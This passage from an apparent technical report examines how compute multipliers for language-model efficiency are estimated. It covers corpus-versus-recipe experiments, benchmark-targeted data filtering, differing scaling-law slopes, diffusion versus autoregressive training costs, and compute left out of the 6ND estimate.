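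Patel and Han ran the most direct test so far of how much each part of a recipe contributes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one published model recipe, covering architecture, optimiser, initial settings and learning-rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which its developers filtered from a far larger web crawl.

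They trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, the same text length and the same batch size, so the results exclude gains from better tokenizers. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Loss is a fair measure at this stage because all the models compared were trained on the same kind of text.

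The corpus comparisons switched to OLMES, the set of ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks mentioned earlier. Most of the compute multipliers come from measured curves. A few are extrapolated, but none uses a slope from another model family.

At 10¹⁹ operations, changing from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year (one-standard-deviation range 1.45 to 1.57). Changing the model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year (one-standard-deviation range 1.19 to 1.29). Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger because they did only limited tuning of the learning rates.

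They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A simple formula,

score = average + effect of recipe + effect of corpus,

explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% is a mixture of noise and real interactions, and with only one run for each combination there is no way to tell them apart. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

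That conclusion holds better for scores than for compute. If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to 44. But moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair gave 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Assuming that both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, the compute multipliers are:

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1 | 12.0 |
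| 2025 recipe | 3.7 | about 15 |

The compute saved by each improvement depends on which comes first. The new corpus cuts the required compute by a factor of 12 with the old recipe, but only by about 4 with the new one. The new recipe cuts it by a factor of 3.7 on the old corpus and about 1.25 on the new one. The new corpus saves more than the new recipe in either order, but only slightly more if the recipe changes first. Even if the gains in test score add, the compute savings may not multiply, because a one-point gain can require a different proportional increase in compute at different points on the curve.

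The results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText, but models trained on it did much worse. Its 22 sources include medical papers, patents, code and parliamentary proceedings, and little of this helps with simple English multiple-choice questions. On a programming benchmark, the Pile would probably have looked like an improvement over OpenWebText. The NeoX recipe fell behind the GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks at the largest budget despite a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu text, perhaps because of noise in the scores.

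### Would the result hold for large models?

The largest budget in this experiment is tiny. Meta used 8,400 times as much compute to train even the smallest Llama 2 model.

Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less at larger scale. A small model can store little, so poor text wastes some of its capacity, while a large one can learn something from almost any text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a long training run then has to repeat. *DataDecide* covers larger models, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* provides the best evidence on this point. In its experiments, the best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ operations to the top 30% at 10²³. The ranking of filtered and unfiltered corpora can even reverse as compute grows.

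The recipe probably matters more at larger scale. Much of the work on architecture since 2019 has aimed to keep very large training runs stable or to split them across many chips. Experiments with small models don't measure the benefit of this work, because those models would have trained successfully without it. They also don't measure the benefit of changes that make a finished model cheaper to run.

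Both considerations suggest that the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 overstates the importance of data for the largest models. But the experiment could also understate it, because most of the corpora are selections from the same web crawl. Patel and Han did not test text written by language models, material commissioned from human experts or newly acquired sources, all of which could make data more important. The overall gain of 1.57-fold a year is also well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3-fold, as one would expect if some improvements help only in larger runs.

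### Filtering with benchmarks in mind

The 2025 corpus has a more specific problem. To build it, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025, *Ultra-FineWeb*) took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 billion, with a candidate set of texts making up 30% of the mix. If the candidate set improved the model's results, they used its texts as examples of good text. The sets they kept included textbooks, instruction data and educational text written by language models. They then trained a simple classifier to pick out web pages that resembled these examples.

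The developers of the corpus that did best in Patel and Han's experiment judged the finished corpus on nine English benchmarks, all of which are also in OLMES. They had therefore measured their progress on nearly the same tests that the experiment used.

The improvement was also uneven across benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either FineWeb, a web corpus, or Ultra-FineWeb, a subset they had selected for its resemblance to textbooks. The average score was 42.3% with FineWeb and 45.9% with Ultra-FineWeb, a gain of 3.6 points. Scores on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, rose by 11.4 and 10.5 points and accounted for two thirds of the total gain. MMLU scores rose by 3.4 points, while scores on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA and the language test WinoGrande each changed by less than half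 a point.

Their forecast for a model with 8 billion parameters has the same pattern. They used Xiao and colleagues' method from the densing law to estimate the effect of replacing only the high-quality part of another training mix with Ultra-FineWeb. The predicted score on MATH rose from 26% to 59%, while the predicted score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, stayed at 85%. They extrapolated from models with at most 800 million parameters, so the size of the gain on MATH is doubtful.

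A corpus filtered to suit particular benchmarks can also contain text that is better in general. One way to check is to filter for some benchmarks and evaluate the model on others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* took this approach, ranking web pages by their similarity to the training questions of chosen benchmarks. It used the resulting corpora to train 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens.

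| Web pages chosen for similarity to | Average score on ten standard benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 56.0% |
| The ten benchmarks themselves | 62.3% |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 52.3% |

Nearly four fifths of the gain remained when the filter used none of the ten tests. This is good evidence that filtering for benchmarks does more than prepare a model for those questions, although the 39 other benchmarks were also mostly familiar kinds of question sets. Filtering for similarity to GitHub lowered the average, which is consistent with the Pile's poor result in Patel and Han's experiment.

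The model whose training data most closely matched the benchmarks did not keep its lead on other tests. In a longer run of 1.4 trillion tokens, the model trained on data chosen for the ten benchmarks scored highest on them, at 66.5%. On the other 39 tests it came third, at 44.2%, behind the model trained on data chosen for those tests (46.4%) and one trained on a standard filtered corpus (46.3%).

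Filtering for a single benchmark had much larger effects. A model trained on data filtered to resemble HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, which is close to chance. A model with the same design and compute, trained on data filtered to resemble MMLU, scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU. Choosing data for all ten tests gave an average compute multiplier of 4.7 compared with no filtering, with individual tests ranging from 1.8 on WinoGrande to 10.4 on ARC-Easy.

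Patel and Han's twelvefold gain is probably real, in that the 2025 corpus would also help on many similar tests, but it doesn't measure how much better the corpus is for every purpose. The gain might be small on WinoGrande alone, and it is uncertain whether the corpus would help or hurt on a programming test.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares two models trained on text from different periods. One is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The other has the same architecture and was trained with the same compute, about 2 × 10²² operations, on modern web pages from FineWeb.

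The web-trained twin did better on the standard tests overall, but many of the questions concern things nobody could have known in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap between the two models. Their scores on basic language understanding and numeracy were already similar, so training on the historical text produced general skills about as well as training on web text did.

This is a rare case in which researchers could identify part of a data effect by sorting the questions. About half the gap came from missing knowledge of the modern world, which is different from inefficient training. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from mistakes in the text.

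The researchers measured the effect of scanning errors separately. Everything printed before 1931 had to go through optical character recognition, software that turns a scanned page into text, and older versions of this software often produce gibberish. The researchers trained models on machine-read text and on human transcriptions of the same works. With equal compute, the machine-read text gave 30% of the "learning efficiency" of the human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning up the text with simple rules raised this to about 70%. If learning efficiency is a ratio of compute, training takes 3.3 times as much compute with uncleaned text as with human transcriptions, and about 1.4 times as much with cleaned text.

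That part of the gap fits the efficiency interpretation well. Both versions of the data contain the same words and subjects, so neither resembles the test more closely, but a model learns more per operation from the cleaner one. Data quality in this narrow sense is quite different from choosing text that resembles the test questions.

Programming is the opposite case. Levine's team gave pairs of old-text and modern models the HumanEval programming test, with several Python functions in the prompt as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, one model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Krajewski and colleagues' web-only models, also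 trained without code, stayed at chance on programming tests.

The historical corpus contains some later material, such as modern introductions to old books, and the 13-billion-parameter model can state some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. The later material probably makes the gap slightly smaller than it would be with a clean corpus.

### Matched pairs and borrowed lines

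In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie alongside two models trained on modern text. Talkie's scores would be easy to misread without the comparison to its modern twin.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
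| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie is only slightly ahead of a seven-year-old model with an eighth of its parameters, and far behind a recent model with less than a third. Against a scaling line fitted to almost any modern model family, its recipe would look extremely inefficient. Its twin, trained on modern text with the same architecture and compute, does better, so the architecture is not the cause.

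When a model is compared against a line fitted to another developer's models, the comparison is between two opposite corners of a table like the one for Patel and Han's results, the old recipe with the old data and the new recipe with the new data. This can give the total of about 15, but not the separate figures of 12.0 and 3.7, however carefully the line is fitted. Finding those requires training a model with the old recipe on the new data, or with the new recipe on the old data.

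Training phi-3-mini's design on Llama 2's data mix would show how much of phi-3-mini's elevenfold multiplier on the Llama 2 line comes from its data. Even a series of much smaller model pairs, with the two models in each pair differing only in which of the two data mixes they were trained on, would give a good indication. Outsiders can't run these experiments because neither Microsoft nor Meta has released its data.

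A matched pair also avoids the uncertainty in the slope of the fitted line. At equal compute, the difference between the two scores is the effect of the data, apart from random variation between runs and in the test. Converting that difference into a compute multiplier still requires models at several budgets, as in Patel and Han's experiment, but those models can be trained with the pair's own two recipes. Because the researchers have both models, they can also change the question format, sort the questions by subject or date, and measure loss on any text.

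Even comparing two models that differ only in their training data cannot alone show whether one learned more from the better corpus or was better prepared for the test, since both effects come from the data. Giving all of Patel and Han's models the same practice before testing them would help to show how much of the twelvefold gain remains. MMLU would be of little use for this because, in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, scores rose above chance only at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations even after practice, which is 56 times the most compute Patel and Han used. The experiment would need easier tests or considerably larger models.

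## What happens when the lines have different slopes

A compute multiplier calculated from one new model applies at that model's scale. It also applies to larger models only if models trained with the new recipe follow a line parallel to the reference line, and one model isn't enough to determine whether they do.

Suppose the reference family follows E = A × C^(−α) and the new recipe follows E = B × C^(−β), where A and B set the heights of the two lines. A new model with training compute C has an error of B × C^(−β). The reference family reaches that error at the compute C₂ for which

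A × C₂^(−α) = B × C^(−β).

Solving for C₂ and dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

C₂/C = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

If the slopes are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new recipe's line is steeper, the multiplier grows with compute; if it is shallower, the multiplier shrinks with compute and eventually falls below 1.

Take α = 0.20 and β = 0.24. Ten times the compute cuts the reference family's error by 37% and the new recipe's by 42%, a difference that is hard to see on a chart. But the exponent β/α − 1 is 0.2, so the multiplier grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, with every tenfold rise in compute. If the two lines happen to cross at 10²¹ operations, the multipliers are:

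| Compute of the new model | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| 10²¹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 1.6 |
| 10²³ | 2.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.3 |

A developer would reject the recipe after trying it at 10²⁰ operations but report a sixfold gain after trying it at 10²⁵. Published families usually have too few models to reveal such a difference in slope. For example, the 95% interval for the Llama 2 slope, from 0.18 to 0.30, contains both 0.20 and 0.24.

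When the slopes differ, the multiplier also depends on whether we fix the compute of the new model or the old one. In this example, a new model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a multiplier of 4.0. If we fix the old model's compute at 10²⁴ instead, the new recipe would match it with 10^23.5 operations, a multiplier of 3.2. Meta calculated its tenfold figure for Muse Spark the second way, by comparing an older model with a line fitted to small new ones.

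### One slope for the whole field

Anyone who wants a single rate of progress across many developers has to assume a common slope, and the obvious place to get one is a well-documented model family. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with three generations of Meta's models. They first combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

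capability = k × ln C + b.

Here k is the slope of capability rather than error, and b measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated k within one family, used it to calculate b for all the other models, and measured how fast b rose each year. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The table gives the results with 95% intervals. The fourth column tracks the most capable models at each date, and the last column tracks the models with the highest b.

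| Reference family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain, most capable models | Yearly efficiency gain, best recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

The models being measured are the same in every row. Changing only the reference family moves the main estimate from 4 to 20.

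A flatter family, meaning one with a lower k, raises the estimate in two ways. First, it increases Δb. Frontier models improve partly because developers use more compute, so if compute adds less capability, better recipes must account for more of the improvement. Second, the formula divides Δb by k, so a lower k converts each unit of capability into more compute. With Δb held at LLaMA's 0.30, lowering k from 0.18 to 0.12 would raise the yearly gain from about 5 to about 12, and the increase in Δb would raise it further.

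Ho and colleagues don't know why the LLaMA 3.1 line is so flat. They trust its estimate less than the other two but found no strong reason to leave it out. They averaged the three slopes to get their central figure of 6 times a year.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. They are calculated from the scatter in b over time, apparently with k fixed at the family's value, even though each k was estimated from only four models. The larger problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they assume progress raises b without changing k. A recipe that changed k would save more compute at some scales than at others, and they did not have enough data to test for such a change.

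### The same models with different slopes

Testing for a difference in slope takes many models trained in a uniform way. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 of them, 85 on each of three corpora, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. They wanted to know whether a model's weak subjects catch up with its strong ones as compute grows. They divided one loss by the other and fitted

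ratio = γ × C^Δ,

where γ sets the initial gap and Δ is the slope of the baseline subject minus the slope of the other one. A negative Δ means that the gap closes. The same formula would work for two recipes on one test.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects narrowed as compute increased. Models trained on CommonPile, a corpus of openly licensed text, started out 29% worse on the humanities than on science and engineering, but by 10²⁰ operations all subject groups were within 5% of each other. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, which mixes web pages with machine-written rephrasings, loss over the same range of compute fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering answers and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities answers.

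Those endpoints imply slopes of 0.098 for science and engineering and 0.146 for the humanities, using the same models. A new model with a loss 10% below the line on both groups of subjects would get a compute multiplier of 2.9 on science and engineering but 2.1 on the humanities, so there would be no single multiplier.

Performance on regional varieties of English did not converge in this way. With each tenfold increase in compute, the models' performance on Canadian English improved by 0.3% to 0.5% relative to American English. Sri Lankan and Nigerian English fell further behind by up to 0.9%, and Singaporean English hardly changed. Among models trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, the lines for Canadian and Sri Lankan English crossed at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Among those trained on CommonPile, Singaporean English overtook Nigerian English at about 6 × 10¹⁹.

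The slopes correlated with the number of English speakers each country had online when linguists collected the test samples (0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties). The initial gaps showed no clear correlation with that number. This suggests that the amount of relevant text in the training data affects how fast a model improves on a subject, not just where it starts. If that holds more widely, models from two developers with different data mixes should have different slopes on at least some benchmarks.

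The dialect effects are small, and Held and colleagues interpret a difference in slope only if its sign is statistically significant in a bootstrap test. Few comparisons between published families could meet that standard.

### Filters that lose their advantage

The lines cross in one study of data filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages used in most training corpora, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text until improvement slowed or their compute ran out. They scored the models by their loss on three other collections of text.

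The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six at low compute and the best at high compute. The change required models with at least 330 million parameters, and the 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions.

Part of the explanation is that the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of good text, which a long training run has to repeat thousands of times. But large models also seem to learn something from poor text. The researchers shuffled the words in web documents and added this text to the original sample, in amounts up to eight times its size. At 330 million parameters, every mixture except the one with the most shuffled text eventually beat the original sample alone.

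The lines cross at a higher level of compute as the supply of text grows. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard filter, after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens puts the crossing near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time. Two ways of extrapolating gave nearly the same answer, but both start from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl, and the experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models or synthetic text.

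For a compute multiplier, the narrowing gap between the lines matters more than the point where they cross, because a filter's advantage shrinks long before it disappears. This is another reason Patel and Han's 12-fold gain may not carry over to a frontier run.

### The gap between diffusion and autoregressive models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and fills in several at once, which can make it faster to run. Diffusion models have a reputation for needing a lot of compute to train, and a widely cited 2025 study by Nie and colleagues found that they need about 16 times as much as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

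In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, using about 1,700 models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations each. They kept the earlier study's training data and most of its settings. Using its scoring method, they found a compute gap of 17.8x, close to the original figure. They then made one change after another.

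| Change | Diffusion compute ÷ autoregressive compute |
|---|---|
| Original scoring method | 17.8 |
| Exact loss | 12.8 |
| Training in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

The first change was to the scoring method. The original method calculates an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss by averaging over random orders of filling in the tokens. In practice, such a model fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Scoring the same models in that order gives an exact loss, and it removed more than a quarter of the apparent gap.

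The other changes altered the models. Block training divides the text into short blocks. The model produces the blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. Splitting the network into an encoder for the finished text and a decoder for the hidden tokens means each training step uses less compute. Nearly all large diffusion models now use blocks, so the figure of 16 no longer describes them. The lowest figures need some care because the gap closes partly as a result of the models becoming less like diffusion models. A block of one token would amount to ordinary left-to-right generation. Smaller blocks also reduce the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

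Wang and colleagues also counted the compute used to relate tokens to each other, which the 6 × N × D estimate ignores. It accounts for 29% of the training compute in their smallest full-sequence diffusion model and 17% in an autoregressive model of the same size. Because these shares differ this much, the omission doesn't cancel out in the ratio of the two compute figures.

The fitted slopes are 0.0618 for the autoregressive models and 0.0659 for diffusion models without blocks. Diffusion therefore narrows the gap by only about 14% for each tenfold rise in compute. If extended, the two lines would meet near 10³⁷ operations, 10¹⁷ times the largest budget in the study.

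Even this small difference in slope changes the headline compute ratio. A diffusion model trained with 10²⁰ operations used 12.8 times the compute that an autoregressive model would need to match it. To match an autoregressive model trained with 10²⁰ operations, a diffusion model would need 10.5 times as much compute. Wang and colleagues prefer the first figure because both of its compute values lie within the range they measured, while the second requires extending the diffusion line about tenfold.

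A few larger runs at 3 × 10²⁰ operations tested the extrapolation. Every line predicted a loss about 1.1% too low, but the differences between the lines were almost exactly as predicted. At a slope of 0.0618, a 1.1% error in only one line would shift the multiplier by nearly 20%. Most of that error cancelled because all the lines were off by a similar amount. When model families are trained on different data, their lines may be off by different amounts, so the errors may not cancel.

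### Progress that appears only at scale

If newer recipes tend to have steeper lines, some of what looks like steady invention may come from spending more compute on older inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, makes this argument about the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

Researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at many small sizes, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a power law to the rest. The slope was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. In the formula for unequal slopes, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

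The later transformer improvements they tested had much less effect. Four of them together, including newer activation functions and position encodings, cut the required compute by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.43. The slope changed only from 0.089 to 0.093, but by the same formula even that difference would nearly double the multiplier over six powers of ten.

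The benefit of switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens also depends on scale, but less regularly. The two approaches perform about equally well near 10²⁰ operations. Above that, following Kaplan's advice takes increasingly more compute to reach the same performance, rising to about ten times as much at the largest scales.

Extrapolated to a 2025 frontier run of 2 × 10²³ operations, all the innovations together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 21,400 relative to an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 91% of that reduction comes from the two scale-dependent changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) compares the factor of 21,400 with the gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations, which is only a factor of 155. The larger factor implies that efficiency doubled about every 7 months, and the smaller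 one implies about every 13 months. The transformer accounts for most of the smaller factor too.

The choice of reference line can determine whether a series of models shows any measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built to the same design and trained with more compute each year. Their compute multiplier relative to the LSTM line grows by 63% a year, even though the design never changes. Gundlach and colleagues assume that ordinary transformers need twice as much compute as these models at every scale, so the multiplier relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2.

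The sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The largest transformers had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the extrapolation covers a factor of a million. A revision of the paper lowered the total gain between 2012 and 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to a quarter in either direction gives a revised total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

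The paper may still understate the role of scale, because it treats the gain from the mixture-of-experts design as a constant factor of two. Forethought points to two other studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates differ by more than the difference in scale could explain, but both studies found that the gain keeps rising with compute.

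### Measuring close to the current scale

The dispute over these results mostly concerns forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster while the amount of computing hardware stays about the same. In the usual models, whether this happens depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If past efficiency gains needed growing compute, an r estimated from them is too high for forecasting what happens when compute stops growing.

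Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. The distortion is large when someone compares today's models with a design from many years ago. In one of his invented examples, a new design saves a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it and a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold. But AI companies probably compare each new recipe with the one from a few months earlier, and compute grows much less in that time.

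He illustrates this with more made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the multiplier is 3.3. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the corrected multiplier is 2.5.

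The formula for unequal slopes supports his reasoning about short intervals. With slopes of 0.20 and 0.24, a threefold rise in compute inflates the multiplier by 25%, while a thousandfold rise inflates it fourfold. For transformers measured against LSTMs, the inflation factors are 1.5 and 15. Updating the reference recipe also helps because the new reference includes last year's inventions, so their growing benefit no longer counts as progress.

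"Small" may still understate the difference in Davidson's own example. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, we should compare the logarithms of 3.3 and 2.5, and the first is about 30% larger. That could matter if r is close to the threshold for an explosion. Davidson is also guessing at how companies make these measurements, and he asks them to publish the data needed for the correction. Forethought's note adds that scale-dependence could even make fast progress at constant compute more likely, if very large training runs reveal useful algorithms that nobody could have found at smaller scales.

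His reply helps least with public comparisons, which often use old reference families. The problem mostly doesn't affect the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, because the two models used about the same compute. Comparing a 2026 frontier model with the Llama 2 line is fully exposed to it, because the newer model's compute is far beyond the old family's range. A recent reference family with a model near the same compute would reduce the distortion, but only the developer can measure how much remains, by training the new recipe at the older scale.

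## What the compute count and the error score leave out

Unequal slopes can distort a compute multiplier even when every point is plotted correctly, and the points are often misplaced. The horizontal axis leaves out some compute and doesn't account for differences in how effectively training compute was used. On the vertical axis, a correct answer counts as an error if the answer key is wrong.

Mistakes in the compute count have a predictable effect on the multiplier. If the new model really took twice the published compute, its true multiplier is half the published one, whatever the slope of the line. If instead every reference model took twice the published compute, the true multiplier is double the published one. A mistake that changes every model's compute by the same factor cancels out.

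### Equal compute can buy different losses

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss formula described earlier,

L = E + A / N^p + B / D^q,

to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), then looked for the lowest loss at a fixed value of 6 × N × D. Under that constraint a developer can have more parameters or more tokens, but not both. A very small model has a high loss because of the term A / N^p, however much it reads, while a very large one reads too little, which makes B / D^q high. The best split is in between, at about 20 tokens for each parameter.

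Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked this rule after noticing that Hoffmann's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with each of three ways of counting parameters, and fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. If the ratio is the same at every compute budget, p and q are equal, and they estimated p at about 0.35 in their refit.

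With equal exponents, the two terms above E are the same size at the best split. Suppose a developer instead uses R tokens per parameter, with the same compute. The model then has fewer parameters by a factor of √(R/20) and more tokens by the same factor, so the part of the loss above E is larger than it could have been by a factor of

F = ½ × [(R/20)^(p/2) + (R/20)^(−p/2)].

At the best split, this part of the loss falls as C^(−p/2). A well-split model could therefore match the over-trained one with F^(2/p) times less compute. For the Llama 2 family, with p = 0.35, the results are:

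| Llama 2 model | Tokens per parameter | Loss above the floor, compared with the best split | Compute needed at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 286 | 11% higher | 4.6 × 10²² (55% of actual) |
| 13B | 154 | 6% higher | 1.1 × 10²³ (70%) |
| 34B | 59 | 2% higher | 3.7 × 10²³ (90%) |
| 70B | 29 | 0.2% higher | 8.3 × 10²³ (99%) |

By this estimate, the compute Meta used for the 7B model could have trained a model with 26 billion parameters on 530 billion tokens, which would have reduced the part of the loss above the floor by 10%. Meta may still have made the right choice because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute.

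Because Meta trained every size on the same 2 trillion tokens, the penalty falls mainly on the small models, which raises the left end of the reference line and makes the line too steep. Replacing each model's compute with the figure in the last column while keeping the same MMLU errors lowers the slope from 0.238 to 0.189. This assumes that models with equal loss have equal scores regardless of how their compute was divided, which Gadre and colleagues and several other teams have found to be roughly true.

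At the corrected slope, an error a tenth below the line gives a multiplier of 1.74 instead of 1.56. But correcting for over-training also reduces the compute that Llama 2 would have needed to reach a given score, which lowers the multiplier. The two effects cancel for a new model with an MMLU error of about 32%, close to that of Llama 2 70B. After the correction, the multiplier drops from 1.56 to 1.34 for the invented model in the middle of the Llama 2 range and rises from 1.56 to 3.2 for the one at ten times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Most recent models score better than Llama 2 70B, so the fixed token count makes their multipliers too low.

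New models may also be over-trained, which lowers their multipliers. For example, Microsoft trained phi-3-mini on about 870 tokens per parameter, and correcting for that would roughly triple its multiplier of 11.

The bias is more complicated in families with a wider range of sizes. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. That is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model (125 million parameters) and 1.7 for the largest (175 billion). By the same formula, the smallest model used six times the compute it needed and the largest used 1.7 times. Under-training the largest models therefore offsets part of the steepening.

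These corrections are rough. For the compute that Hoffmann and colleagues gave to Chinchilla, their fitted formula puts the best size at 40 billion parameters, which implies about 60 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Using 60 gives a corrected Llama 2 slope of 0.222. The formula is also unreliable outside the range of its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it predicts the losses of larger models badly, and does worse as the difference in compute grows. The largest model in Hoffmann's data took at most 4.8 × 10²² operations to train, fewer than the smallest Llama 2 model. A developer can avoid the problem by training its reference family with the same number of tokens per parameter at every size. Outsiders can at least calculate the multiplier with both slopes.

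### Work that the formula leaves out

The estimate of 6 × N × D covers only the new model's own pretraining run. It leaves out compute that other models may have used, for instance to generate some of the training text. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model computes probabilities for each next token, and the new model is trained to match them. Reinforcement learning adds further compute, since the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them.

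Developers rarely publish these amounts, but the operation counts behind the 6ND formula (two per parameter to process or write a token, and four more to learn from it) show how large they could be. The examples in the table are invented.

| Work left out | Operations per token | Example | Addition to 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training text | 2 × the writer's parameters | A model ten times as large writes 30% of the text | 100% |
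| Teaching by distillation | 2 × the teacher's parameters | A teacher ten times as large processes all the text | 333% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 8 × N | The attempts contain a tenth as many tokens as the pretraining text | 13% |

These omissions make the new model look more efficient than it is, provided the older family used less of what was left out. If generating training text with a larger model doubled the compute, a published multiplier of 10 should be 5. The actual compute could be higher, because developers discard some of the generated text, or lower, because they can train several models on the same text. The table also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which is reasonable for a company that already owns such a model but not for a newcomer who needs one. Only developers have the records needed to correct the multiplier properly.

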